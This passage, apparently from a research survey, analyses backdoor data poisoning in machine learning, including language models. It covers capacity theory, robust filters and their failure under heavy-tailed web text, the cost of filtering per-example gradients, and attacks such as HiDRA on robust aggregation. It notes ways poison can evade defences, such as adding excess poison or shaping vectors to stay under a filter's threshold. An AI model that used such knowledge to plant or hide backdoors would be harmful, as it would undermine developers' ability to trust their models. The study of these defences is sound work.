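*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) extends the idea beyond linear models. It considers problems with two labels, where the learner chooses from a class H of classifiers that includes a true classifier h*, which labels every input correctly. As in BadNets, the attacker adds triggered examples with the wrong label to the training set. The trigger must not change an input's correct label. The learner then picks a classifier from H that makes the fewest errors on the training set. The attack succeeds if this classifier remains accurate on clean data but gives nearly all triggered inputs the attacker's label.

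Whether this is possible depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. It is the largest number k for which there are k separate, nonempty sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k such that, for every choice of labels b₁, …, b_k, some classifier in H

- gives every input in Xᵢ the label bᵢ, for each i, and
- agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1.

In other words, it is the number of extra groups of inputs that the learner can label arbitrarily without losing accuracy on clean data. For backdoors, the relevant groups are those an attacker can create by adding a permitted trigger to the clean inputs of one class.

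They prove that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least one, and that no attack can meet their criteria if it is zero. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is of order

(V + log(1/δ)) / a

where a is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, δ is the probability that the attack fails altogether, and V is the VC dimension of H. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which classifiers in H can assign every possible combination of labels.

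This formula doesn't include the number of clean examples, so the attacker's share of the data can shrink towards zero without making the attack fail. This fits the language-model experiments, in which the number of poisoned examples needed stayed nearly constant. But the formula doesn't explain why that number was so small. For linear classifiers with 10,000 inputs, V is about 10,000, so a backdoor with a 10% failure rate would take around 100,000 poisoned examples, ignoring constant factors. The estimate is this large because the proof covers every way of choosing among classifiers that fit the training data equally well. Peinemann and colleagues show that far fewer poisoned examples can be enough against a specific training method.

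For a linear classifier, if the clean data occupy only s of d dimensions, the memorization capacity is at least d − s. If d is much larger than s and the clean classes are well separated, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused. If the clean data instead cover a whole convex region, the capacity is zero, which agrees with the regression example.

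For more flexible classifiers, full coverage doesn't rule out a backdoor. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches four times along the way. A learner that allows ten switches has six to spare. Mislabeling a single point takes two, so the learner can memorize at least three such points, which clean data hit with probability zero. Large neural networks can fit many irrelevant patterns, so more clean data alone probably won't remove their spare capacity.

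A learner can detect some backdoor attacks by deliberately limiting its capacity. Manoj and Blum prove that if the trigger is no longer than the margin separating the clean classes, and the attacker adds enough poison, no linear classifier with that margin fits the whole training set. The learner can then tell that something is wrong with the data, but not which examples are poisoned.

The theory assumes that a perfect classifier exists and that it chooses between two outputs. Real data contain mislabelled and ambiguous examples, so there is rarely a perfect classifier, and language models choose among far more than two outputs. A capacity of zero also doesn't mean that a backdoor would noticeably raise the average error, because the definition counts only backdoors that cause no errors at all on clean data. If one clean input in a billion contains the trigger, the capacity can be zero even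 though the backdoor would raise the average error by only a billionth. The theorem would exclude this attack because a backdoored model could not perfectly fit a large enough clean dataset, but a real developer wouldn't notice such a small increase in error.

An attacker who targets one ordinary input needs no trigger and no gap in the data. In the theory of such attacks, a test input is drawn at random, and the attacker sees it before poisoning a fraction ε of the training set. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* shows that, when a perfect classifier exists, the best achievable error under this attack is proportional to εV, where V is the VC dimension of the hypothesis class. The average error can be of order ε for many hypothesis classes. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and V = 10,000, the targeted error is about 1%. For a network whose VC dimension runs into the billions, εV exceeds 1 at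 the same ε, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The situation is worse when no classifier is perfect. According to *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), an adversary can then push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% by contaminating a fraction of the training data on the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, that is about 10,000 of them. This result concerns the worst possible data distribution, so natural data may be less vulnerable.

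### Robust optimization against backdoors

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry tested whether methods for robust optimization could find backdoor examples in practice. Their main experiments used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 training images each. With 500 poisoned images added to one class, the classifiers gave the attacker's label to about 90% or more of the triggered test images. Their accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%, about the same as without poison.

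Tran and colleagues note that the robust methods available at the time, including Sever, were designed against attacks that lower test accuracy, and report that these methods could not reliably detect the poisoned examples. They report this in one sentence, without figures or details of the settings, so it is weak evidence about any particular method.

Sever might fail here because it relies on poisoned examples having large gradients. A network that has learned the backdoor fits both the clean and the poisoned examples, so both have small gradients. Sever may then stop without removing the poison, and its theorem allows this. Tran and colleagues instead applied robust statistics to the network's representations, where the poisoned images stood out.

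### Could the loss include triggered inputs?

One possible reply is that the developer is measuring the wrong average. If triggered inputs were part of the loss, a backdoor would raise it. Manoj and Blum define such a loss for a set T of possible triggers:

L_T(h) = the probability that h gives the wrong label to a clean input after some trigger in T

A classifier with low L_T on clean data can't have an effective backdoor that uses any trigger in T. Minimizing this loss on the training set also makes the poison harder to fit. Suppose the attacker adds a mark to pictures of cats and labels them as dogs. If the learner adds the same mark to clean pictures of cats and keeps their correct label, the poisoned labels contradict the correct ones.

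Manoj and Blum prove that, given enough data, a learner who can minimize L_T either obtains a classifier without the backdoor or finds that the training set is corrupted. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the minimum loss on the training set rose with the share of poisoned examples, as the theory predicts. They also prove that learning a classifier with low L_T is nearly equivalent to removing enough of the poisoned examples from the training set, so changing the loss doesn't avoid the problem of filtering.

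The reply works only if the developer knows a set T that includes the attacker's trigger. For images, T might contain every small change to the pixels, but Tran and colleagues point out that common definitions of "small" exclude their triggers, some of which set a single pixel to a very different colour. For text, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and a trigger can also be a topic or a situation. A large enough T would include changes that alter the correct answer, so no model could have a low loss on every change in T.

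Finding one trigger may not be enough either. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) concerns image classifiers in which other triggers remain after a defence has neutralised the known one.

A developer could instead give more weight to situations in which a failure would do serious harm, such as requests that lead an agent to download and run code. If such requests make up a share q of clean inputs and the excess error over all inputs is at most s, the excess error on these requests could be as high as s/q. Training on a loss restricted to these requests could reduce that error, but a low average loss on them still would not rule out a backdoor. If only one such request in a million mentions the attacker's file path, a model can handle these requests well on average and still run the attacker's code when the path appears.

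The developer faces a harder problem without any knowledge of the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies defence against an attack designed to work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defence is exactly as hard as learning. If it is limited, defence is easier than learning for some classes of functions, but impossible for classes rich enough to hide how a program works. The attacker in this setting chooses the model's function directly, as in model poisoning. Someone who can only add training examples has less control, so the impossibility result doesn't rule out a defence against data poisoning.

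## Do real training data meet the assumptions?

The strong contamination model lets the adversary change its share of the data almost arbitrarily, but it makes strong assumptions about the rest. In the usual definition, which *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) follows, the clean samples are independent draws from one distribution and the algorithm receives ε as an input. The filter's error bounds also require a clean majority and a limit on the clean data's variance or tails. Web text and instruction data fit each of these conditions poorly.

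### Many sources, many copies

A corpus can span hundreds of languages and topics without breaking the first assumption. If a developer picks documents at random from a large pool, each one is an independent draw from a single mixture distribution. But the differences between a legal contract and a song lyric then count as variance, just as an attacker's shift does.

The independence assumption fails more plainly, because people copy text. For the Arabic-centric model *Jais 3* (2026), deduplication removed 23.5% of the literature collections and 20.6% of a further set of Arabic documents. Ten thousand copies of a page carry no more information than one, so the effective sample is smaller than the document count. The copies also form a tight cluster, which a filter could flag as poison if the page is unusual.

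The proofs need independence only to show that the clean sample is stable, and deduplication helps restore that stability. It doesn't remove the poison, though. When Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication to their pipeline, the same number of poisoned pages survived.

### Heavy tails

The best error rates apply to clean data with tails like a bell curve's, which word counts don't have. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, assume Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the rarest would make up about one in every 1.2 million words of text. A coordinate that equals 1 when that word occurs and 0 otherwise would have a standard deviation of about 0.0009, so every occurrence would lie about 1,100 standard deviations from the mean.

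This coordinate's variance is below one millionth, so it easily satisfies a bound on variance. It fails only the stronger condition on tails. Whitening would worsen the problem, because scaling the coordinate up to a variance of 1 would put each genuine use of the word 1,100 units from the mean.

Gradients may fail even the weaker condition. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, link heavy-tailed gradient noise in language modelling to Zipf's law and note that the noise in vision tasks is typically more concentrated. Researchers have tested many of the defences on image classifiers, which may therefore be a favourable case. To reflect the noise seen in training, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, assume only that the average of its pth power is finite for some p above 1 and at most 2, so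 the variance can be infinite if p is below 2. Measurements on Qwen3-4B in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) show heavy tails in fine-tuning too.

When tails are heavier, an attacker can move the mean further by deleting rare large values, and no estimator can undo this. Suppose one clean value in a million is large, the rest are zero, and the attacker can corrupt a fraction ε = 10⁻⁶ of the data. If the clean variance is at most about 1, the large values are at most 1,000, and deleting them moves the mean by up to 0.001. If only the average of the 1.2th power is at most 1, they can be as large as 100,000, and deleting them can move the mean by 0.1.

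A finite dataset can't have infinite variance, as *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling* (2026) points out for training that samples from a fixed set of examples. A bound σ² on the variance therefore always exists. But if the data are heavy-tailed, the bound may depend on a handful of extreme examples, and the developer can't estimate it reliably from a small trusted sample that contains none of them.

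### A harmless group that looks like poison

A filter can fail, for example, on a mixture of a main group and two small groups that lie in perpendicular directions from it. Each group has variance 1 in every direction and enough data that chance variation is negligible.

| Group | Share of data | Distance from main group | Variance it adds along its direction | Shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
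| Main group | 99.4% | – | – | – |
| Harmless subgroup | 0.5% | 20 | 1.99 | 0.1 |
| Poison | 0.1% | 4 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

The variance in the fourth column is share × (1 − share) × distance². A filter with ε correctly set to 0.1% stops when the largest variance is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or about 1.02. On its first pass, it finds a variance of 2.99 along the subgroup's direction and removes the subgroup. The largest remaining variance is 1.016, which is below that threshold, so the filter stops with all the poison still in the data. Removing the subgroup moves the mean by 0.1, whereas the poison had moved it by only 0.004.

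Raising ε doesn't protect the subgroup from the filter, because the threshold 1 + 3ε log(1/ε) never exceeds about 2.1. To keep the subgroup, the developer would have to drop the assumption that clean data have variance 1 and allow a variance of, say, 3. The same 0.1% of poison could then be placed almost 45 units from the mean without triggering the filter, and would shift the mean by 0.045 instead of 0.004, about eleven times as much.

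### Who gets filtered out

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on two datasets of photographs in *Like Oil and Water*. They used EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes training images whose gradients are isolated from the others. One dataset showed land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water, and its smallest group was water birds on land. The other showed faces labelled blond or not blond, and its smallest group was blond men.

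EPIc removed these groups at about the same rate as the poison, and far faster than the large groups. Accuracy on the worst-off group was 3.2 to 14.3 percentage points lower with ordinary EPIc than with a version that the researchers prevented from removing underrepresented images. The largest drop was on the face images, from 54.8% to 40.5%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 94%.

They also tested whether a method meant to help small groups would amplify poison. The method, Just Train Twice, gives extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. On the faces, it picked out 96.7% of the blond men but also 99.9% of the poison. The backdoor then worked on 97.7% of triggered images, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poison out of the extra-weighted set. EPIc isn't a covariance filter, so these results are only indirect evidence about the algorithms with proofs. *Towards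 Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) does test Sever, on classifiers trained to satisfy fairness constraints, and reports that poisoning still caused an obvious loss of accuracy or fairness.

For text, the evidence comes mostly from quality filters, which judge documents by rules or classifiers rather than by variance. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 such filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that filtering by perplexity raised a model's overall score but left it very weak at symbolic tasks such as code, for which training on unfiltered data worked best.

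The Jais 3 developers tested their default filter settings, meant for web text, on other kinds of data. The defaults would have removed 21.3% of the Arabic literature, but the filter removed 4.3% after the developers lifted a limit on word count and made a rule about common words ignore vowel marks. On one instruction dataset, the defaults would have removed 19.4%, compared with 0.4% after changes that included switching off checks for reasoning text. Most of the text the defaults rejected was therefore text the developers wanted to keep.

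### Small groups without a clean majority

Clean text is surely a majority of any large corpus, but not of every part. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web dataset covering more than a thousand languages, reports that over 90% of the text a crawler collects for a rare language is sometimes in a related, more common one. About a third of 1,900 languages had contamination scores above 10%. *Quality at a Glance* (2021) audited 48 languages in an earlier dataset, mC4, and found that most of the content for four of them was in other languages.

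This contamination is accidental, but it shows how little an attacker would need. If a language or topic has fewer than 250 genuine documents, 250 poisoned ones are a majority. In the extreme case of a rare trigger, every document that contains it may be poisoned. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) explains that when outliers can outnumber a real group, an algorithm that has to find every real group must also return some false ones.

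Screening each group separately would stop a filter from mistaking a small group for outliers. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* proposes such a method, which looks for abnormal examples within each subgroup of each class and checks the retrained model on clean validation data. But splitting a corpus can also raise the poisoned fraction within a group. If 250 poisoned documents are all in a language with 2,000 genuine ones, ε for that language is 11%, however large the corpus is.

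Language-specific cleaning also makes mistakes. For languages with contaminated data, the FineWeb2 developers removed documents that contained too few of the language's characteristic words. *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025) examined creole text removed this way and found that most of it was in the right language or at least the right group of creoles.

### When a backdoor is an ordinary feature

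Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than badly calibrated filters. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The poisoned pictures were plausible and their labels were still correct, but models trained on them tended to classify pictures of other things as cats if they contained a hat.

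An attacker may be able to exploit features already in the training data without altering it. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to predict "deer". Suppose hats on cats are naturally common in one training set, and an attacker planted them in another, identical set. An algorithm that receives only the data must treat both sets the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the clean data or the attack.

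Their own assumption is that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains a hat". Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature, in favour of their training label, when k other training examples have it. The feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more such example helps. A successful backdoor must be strong for some k, because the model ignores the trigger without poison and obeys it with enough. The assumption is that, at a particular k, the backdoor is stronger than every other feature that equally many examples share.

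Their algorithm turns this into a search:

1. Train 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of the data.
2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts the networks' output on it from which training examples they saw.
3. Use the formulas' weights to look for a group of examples that strongly help one another, as poisoned examples should.
4. Score each example by how often it appears in such groups, and remove the top 10%.

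The best group provably consists of exactly the examples with the trigger if the backdoor is sufficiently stronger than other features and the linear formulas are accurate. Finding that group is NP-hard, so the practical method runs a greedy search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.

They tested eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% poison. Without a defence, accuracy on triggered images ranged from 10.7% to 75.6%. With their defence, it ranged from 83.1% to 85.1%, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Another defence, based on the assumption that poison doesn't improve accuracy on clean data, did slightly better against six of the attacks but reached only 71.3% against one.

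The assumption failed in one of the eight settings, with 5% poison. Half of the training set already contained so much poison that one more example made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem, but the researchers could diagnose it because they knew which images were poisoned. An attacker might cause this failure on purpose by adding more poison than necessary. The gibberish backdoor in language models needed between 100 and 250 documents, so if an attacker added 2,500, its measured strength with half of the data would probably be near zero.

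Legitimate features can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, for which each additional picture rapidly improves accuracy. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the backdoor would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the backdoor. But a developer does have a reason to tell the two apart, because the pictures of the rare breed are worth keeping. Training 100,000 models is also feasible only when the models are tiny.

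### Guessing the contamination fraction

Theorists often assume that the algorithm is given the corruption level ε, as *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) does "for simplicity", but a developer has to guess it. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) describes how the guarantee depends on that guess, β. If β is at least ε, the error is at most f(β), which grows with β, but there is no guarantee if β is below ε.

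If 1% of the data is actually poisoned, guessing 10% raises the filter's stopping threshold for Gaussian data from about 1.14 to 1.69. Undetected poison can then move the mean twice as far, roughly 0.08 instead of 0.04. Filters that remove a fixed share of the data are more sensitive to a wrong guess. A filter that removes only the guessed share leaves at least nine-tenths of the poison in place if the guess is 0.1%. If the guess is 10%, it removes clean examples that make up at least 9% of the data.

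Even a rough upper bound on the poisoned fraction of web text is hard to justify. Based on Graf and colleagues' figures, an attacker who commented on every page that has comments could poison about 2.4% of the documents in the final corpus, if those pages passed the later filters as often as other pages. That share of documents is about 15,000 times the share of tokens at which the gibberish backdoor worked, and comments are only one route into the data.

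Jain and colleagues give a way to estimate a mean without such a bound. The developer runs the estimator with a series of guesses for ε, each about 10% smaller than the last, and chooses the smallest guess β whose estimate lies within f(β) + f(β′) of the estimate for every larger guess β′. The estimates for guesses above ε are all close to the true mean and therefore to one another. The chosen estimate is close to them too, so its error is at most about three times what it would be if ε were known.

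The method requires the developer to know f, and therefore the variance of the clean data. If the developer knows neither ε nor the variance, no algorithm can do as well. For example, a sample with 90% zeros and 10% larger values could be clean data with a high variance, or constant data with 10% poison. Heavy-tailed gradients are close to this case because their variance is hard to estimate. Jain and colleagues also leave open whether their approach extends to regression and gradient descent.

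Knowing that an estimate is accurate is harder than making it accurate. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, study Gaussian data with covariance I under Huber's model when the developer knows only that ε is at most 5%. A fast algorithm can still achieve the usual error, of order √(d/n) + ε. But any region that contains the true mean with a guaranteed high probability must have a diameter of order

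1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε)

With a million samples per coordinate and ε = 10⁻⁶, the error is about 0.001 and the diameter about 0.5, ignoring constants. Perfectly clean data would remove only the second term of the diameter, because the region must still allow for possible poison. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about 10⁴³ samples per coordinate. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give evidence that computing a small region takes far more samples and time than this formula implies. So a developer without a good bound on ε may have an excellent estimate but be unable to prove that it is accurate.

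### How closely must the data fit?

The theorems can be useful even if their assumptions don't hold exactly. A bound on variance allows mixtures, skewed data and moderately heavy tails, and the resulting error, of order σ√ε, is small when ε is small. At ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, the fraction in the largest gibberish experiment, the error is about 0.001σ. If σ were ten times larger than the developer thought, a filter set to the larger value would still have an error of about 0.01 times the developer's original estimate of σ.

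Learned representations may also fit the assumptions better than raw text does. A network with a few thousand coordinates can't give each word its own, so a rare word probably shares directions with common ones and stands out less. Many language models also rescale each representation to a fixed length. If that length is √d, where d is the number of coordinates, the average variance per coordinate is at most 1. Most of the variance could still lie in a few directions, but a developer can check this on text they trust.

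Better knowledge of the clean data also reduces mistaken removals. *FUSE* (2026) concerns federated learning, where honest participants with unusual data tend to have high losses. A screen based on the size of each update rejected 22.2% to 35.7% of the highest-loss honest updates and 61.1% to 68.6% of the malicious ones. The paper's own method, which uses the geometry of honest updates, rejected at most 9.7% of the highest-loss honest updates and at least 85.7% of the malicious ones.

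If its assumptions hold, the theory also limits how much clean data a filter can remove. Under Sever's proof, for example, the filter can remove up to 11ε of the data, or about 0.002% of the corpus at ε = 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. That loss is negligible on average, but it could include every document containing African American Language in a heavily filtered web corpus such as FineWeb-Edu. *Data Caricatures* found African American Language in only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's documents.

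## Can robust averaging be run on a large model's gradients?

Robust gradient descent and Sever both need a separate gradient for every training example, but ordinary training computes only the sum. In each layer, every token contributes the product of two vectors, the layer's input and an error signal passed back from later layers. A single matrix multiplication adds up these products over all tokens in a batch. *ZEMA* (2026) explains that any statistic about individual examples requires splitting this multiplication at every example boundary. Such a statistic also requires extra communication, because machines that share a batch exchange only summed gradients, and the sum doesn't show how much the examples differed.

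### The cost of separate gradients

One gradient for a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. An ordinary training step stores one such gradient, but storing a separate one for each of 1,000 examples would take 26 terabytes, which would fill about 185 H200 graphics processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The covariance matrix of these gradients would have 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries.

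A filter can run without storing the covariance matrix or all the full gradients at once. The top eigenvector of the covariance of 1,000 gradients is a weighted sum of those gradients after subtracting their mean, and a 1,000-by-1,000 table of inner products is enough to find the weights and each example's score. A developer can build the table one layer at a time, discarding each layer's gradients before moving to the next. For a layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, the 1,000 gradients take up 52 gigabytes, which fits in one processor's memory. A second backward pass over the examples that survive the filter then gives their average gradient.

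The extra arithmetic is also manageable. An ordinary step needs about three multiplications per parameter for each token, or 6.1 million per parameter for 1,000 examples of 2,048 tokens. The table needs at most one multiplication per parameter for each pair of examples, or 1 million per parameter, which adds about 16%. The second backward pass adds up to two-thirds of a step. The filter would therefore almost double the arithmetic in training, and moving terabytes of gradients through memory and between machines would take additional time.

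Software for tracing a model's outputs back to its training data already does much of this work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe a library that keeps either an example's full gradient for a layer or the two sets of vectors that produce it. If aₜ is the layer's input at token t and gₜ the error signal, the inner product of the gradients of examples i and j is

Σₜ Σₛ (aₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ · aₛ⁽ʲ⁾)(gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ · gₛ⁽ʲ⁾)

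This avoids building the gradients, but the work grows with the square of the text's length. The library therefore estimates how much work each method would take and uses the one that takes less. With compressed gradients and 512-token texts, it handled models of up to 110 billion parameters on four H200s. It can also remove low-scoring examples from a batch before the parameters change, as a filter would have to do.

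Fine-tuning can require much less memory. *Traceprop* (2026) computes per-example gradients only for LoRA adapters, which are small matrices that a developer trains while leaving the original parameters fixed. With 10 million adapter parameters, 1,000 gradients take up 20 gigabytes.

### More dimensions than examples

Computing the gradients doesn't solve the statistical problem. Suppose clean gradients have variance 1 in every direction. With n examples in d dimensions, chance alone raises the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance to about

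(1 + √(d/n))²

For a batch of n = 10³ random vectors in d = 10¹⁰ dimensions, the sample variance along the direction of any one example is about d/n = 10⁷, although the true variance is 1. The vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, so nearly all the variance in that direction comes from that one example. Its squared length is about d and it makes up 1/n of the batch, so it contributes about d/n.

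A poisoned gradient of typical length adds the same 10⁷, so the filter can't distinguish it from a clean one. Raising the threshold to allow for chance, as Anderson and Phillips did, stops the filter from deleting clean examples but doesn't help it detect poisoned ones. With ε = 0.1%, the theorem for bounded variance would require about 10¹³ examples per estimate, and the streaming version by Diakonikolas and colleagues would require about 10²³.

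This poison hardly matters by the theorem's measure, because it moves the batch average by √d/n = 100, while the clean average is already off by about √(d/n), or 3,200. But the clean error is spread over ten billion directions, and along the poison's direction it is only about 1/√n = 0.03, some 3,000 times smaller than the poison's push. A developer who knew that direction could spot the poison immediately. Over many batches, the clean errors partly cancel, while repeated pushes in the same direction add up.

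Poisoned gradients that point the same way are easier to find if they are in the same batch. Ten in one batch would raise the largest eigenvalue to about 10⁸, ten times the clean level. The 250 poisoned documents in the gibberish experiments were spread over a whole training run, so few batches would contain more than one.

A filter could instead examine the entire corpus at once. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 260 billion tokens make about 127 million sequences, so d/n is about 100 and clean data would have a largest eigenvalue of about 124. If 250 poisoned sequences had identical gradients of typical length, they would add about 25,600 and be obvious. The real signal would be weaker, because poisoned documents share only part of their text. The gradients would also have to come from a checkpoint that hadn't yet learned the backdoor, because the poisoned sequences' gradients shrink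 once the model fits them. The standard way to find the top eigenvector without storing the gradients takes several passes over the corpus, each needing about as much compute as the original training.

### Gradients that vary in few directions

Real gradients don't vary equally in every direction, so the number of parameters overstates the problem. A better measure is the effective rank,

r = tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖

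which is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators* (2014) shows that the error of a sample covariance depends on r rather than d. If r is 100, a batch of 1,000 gives a reasonable estimate of the largest variance even with ten billion parameters.

Some evidence suggests that training changes a model mainly along a few directions. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) compared checkpoints of a small transformer taken 200 steps apart and found two dominant directions of change. The remaining variation was hundreds of times more uneven than it would be if variance were equal in every direction. But those changes combine many batches, so they are weak evidence about the gradients of single examples. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) measured single-example gradients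 in language models, one weight matrix at a time, and found that their concentration varied from matrix to matrix.

A low effective rank r makes the filter's estimates more reliable but still doesn't expose a lone poisoned example. A poisoned gradient of typical length has squared length tr(Σ), so among n examples it adds tr(Σ)/n to the variance in its own direction, which is r/n times the largest clean variance. If r is much smaller than n, this is too little to notice. With r = 100 and n = 1,000, for example, the poison adds a tenth of the largest clean variance, which doesn't stand out even in a direction where clean gradients hardly vary. If r is much larger than n, the poison adds a lot of variance, but every clean example adds a similar amount in its own direction.

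Whitening would make unusual directions more visible, but it would also give all directions equal variance and so bring back the problem of having far more dimensions than examples. Adam, a common training algorithm for language models, has a similar effect because it divides each coordinate of the average gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. A small error in a normally tiny coordinate can then become a large error in the parameter update, so a bound on the gradient's total error doesn't give an equally good bound on the update's error.

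### Shortcuts

Random projection multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter vector, called a sketch. Sketches approximately preserve the lengths of gradients and the distances between them. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) computes sketches during the backward pass without forming the full gradients.

However, projection concentrates the same total variance in fewer directions, which can hide poison. In the whole-corpus example, sketches of 4,096 numbers would have a clean variance of about 3.2 million in each direction. The 250 poisoned sequences would add 25,600, or 0.8%, which is less than the 1.1% that chance adds to the largest eigenvalue. Sketches of a million numbers would keep the poison detectable but take up about 250 terabytes for the corpus. The theorem still applies to the sketches, but the full gradients may have excess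 variance that a filter can't find in the sketches.

Using only the last layer's gradients avoids most of the computation, but the theorem then covers only the average of that layer's gradients. A poisoned example could have an ordinary gradient in the last layer and an unusual one in earlier layers. The last layer can also be large. The output layer of the 72-billion-parameter model in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) has 8,192 × 262,208, or about 2.1 billion, parameters.

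Taking the median of each coordinate avoids computing eigenvectors, but its worst-case error for data with bounded variance is of order √(εd) instead of √ε. For ε = 0.1% and d = 10¹⁰, that is about 3,200 instead of 0.03. The median also works badly for language. Unless the output layer shares them, the parameters that represent a word at the input get a gradient of zero from any text without that word. If fewer than half of the examples contain the word, their median gradient is zero and the model never learns them.

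Per-example clipping scales down any example's gradient that is longer than some limit C to length C. If k of the n examples in a batch are poisoned, they can then contribute at most kC/n to the average, regardless of the direction of their gradients or what the clean data look like. Clipping requires only the length of each example's gradient, and *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) shows how to compute these lengths with little extra computation. For a layer that processes one vector per example, the gradient's length is the length of the layer's input times the length of its error signal. Developers of language models usually clip the average gradient instead, which limits the size of the step but not the poison's share of it.

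Per-example clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold C, gives a weaker bound than a filter. If C is the typical gradient length √d, a poisoned fraction ε of the examples can still move the average by ε√d. Lowering C doesn't reduce the poison's relative influence, because it shortens the clean gradients too. Once every gradient has length C, a poisoned example has as much influence as a clean one. Clipping also reduces the influence of rare clean examples that legitimately have long gradients.

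### Attacks on robust aggregation

Researchers have tested robust averaging of gradients mostly in distributed and federated learning, where each worker sends a gradient or model update to a server. A worker that may send anything is called Byzantine. The server already receives a separate vector from each worker, so it doesn't need to compute extra gradients, and it often has only about a hundred vectors to compare.

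Krum, an early alternative to the plain average, adds up each vector's distances to its nearest neighbours and uses the vector with the smallest total. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Other methods use the coordinate-wise median, which *Giskard* (2026) adapts to large networks that must keep updates private. Its participants report only whether their value is below a proposed number, and the system repeats this with new numbers to narrow down the median. Each Byzantine participant can change the count of values below a proposed number by at most one.

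These rules share a weakness when gradients are noisy. Suppose each honest gradient equals a true gradient μ plus noise of variance σ² in each of d coordinates. Two honest gradients are about σ√(2d) apart, but if μ is small compared with the noise, a false gradient of −μ is only about σ√d from each honest one. Krum can therefore select the false gradient as the most central, which moves the model in the wrong direction.

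Several published attacks work this way, pointing false gradients away from the honest average and adjusting their length to suit the defence. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) concludes that a robust aggregation rule alone isn't enough and describes methods that also reduce the noise in honest gradients. But the attacks need to control a substantial share of the workers. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) cites earlier work in which these attacks had little effect when fewer than 1% of the vectors were corrupt.

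Filters that search for the direction of largest variance stopped these attacks, but the available versions ran on blocks of about 1,000 coordinates to avoid a huge covariance matrix. Choudhary and colleagues showed that splitting the coordinates this way loses the guarantee. In their attack, HiDRA, all the malicious workers send the same vector, just close enough to the honest workers' vectors to keep the variance in each block below the filter's threshold. This moves the average in each block about as far as the theorem allows, so the total error over c blocks is √c times as large as in one block.

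The threshold was about 4.5 times the clean variance, so a fifth of the workers could shift each block by roughly one standard deviation. The total shift grows with the square root of the number of blocks. It is about 41 standard deviations for a network with 1.7 million parameters, which has 1,700 blocks, and would be about 3,600 for one with 13 billion parameters.

Choudhary and colleagues tested HiDRA on small image classifiers with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. Against the block-wise filter, the attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 7% on handwritten digits, by 70 percentage points on pictures of clothing, and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. When the attacker knew only its own workers' data, the drop on CIFAR-10 shrank to 26 points, but the other two drops hardly changed. The researchers acknowledge that a defence designed against HiDRA could recognize it, since the malicious vectors follow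 a distinctive pattern.

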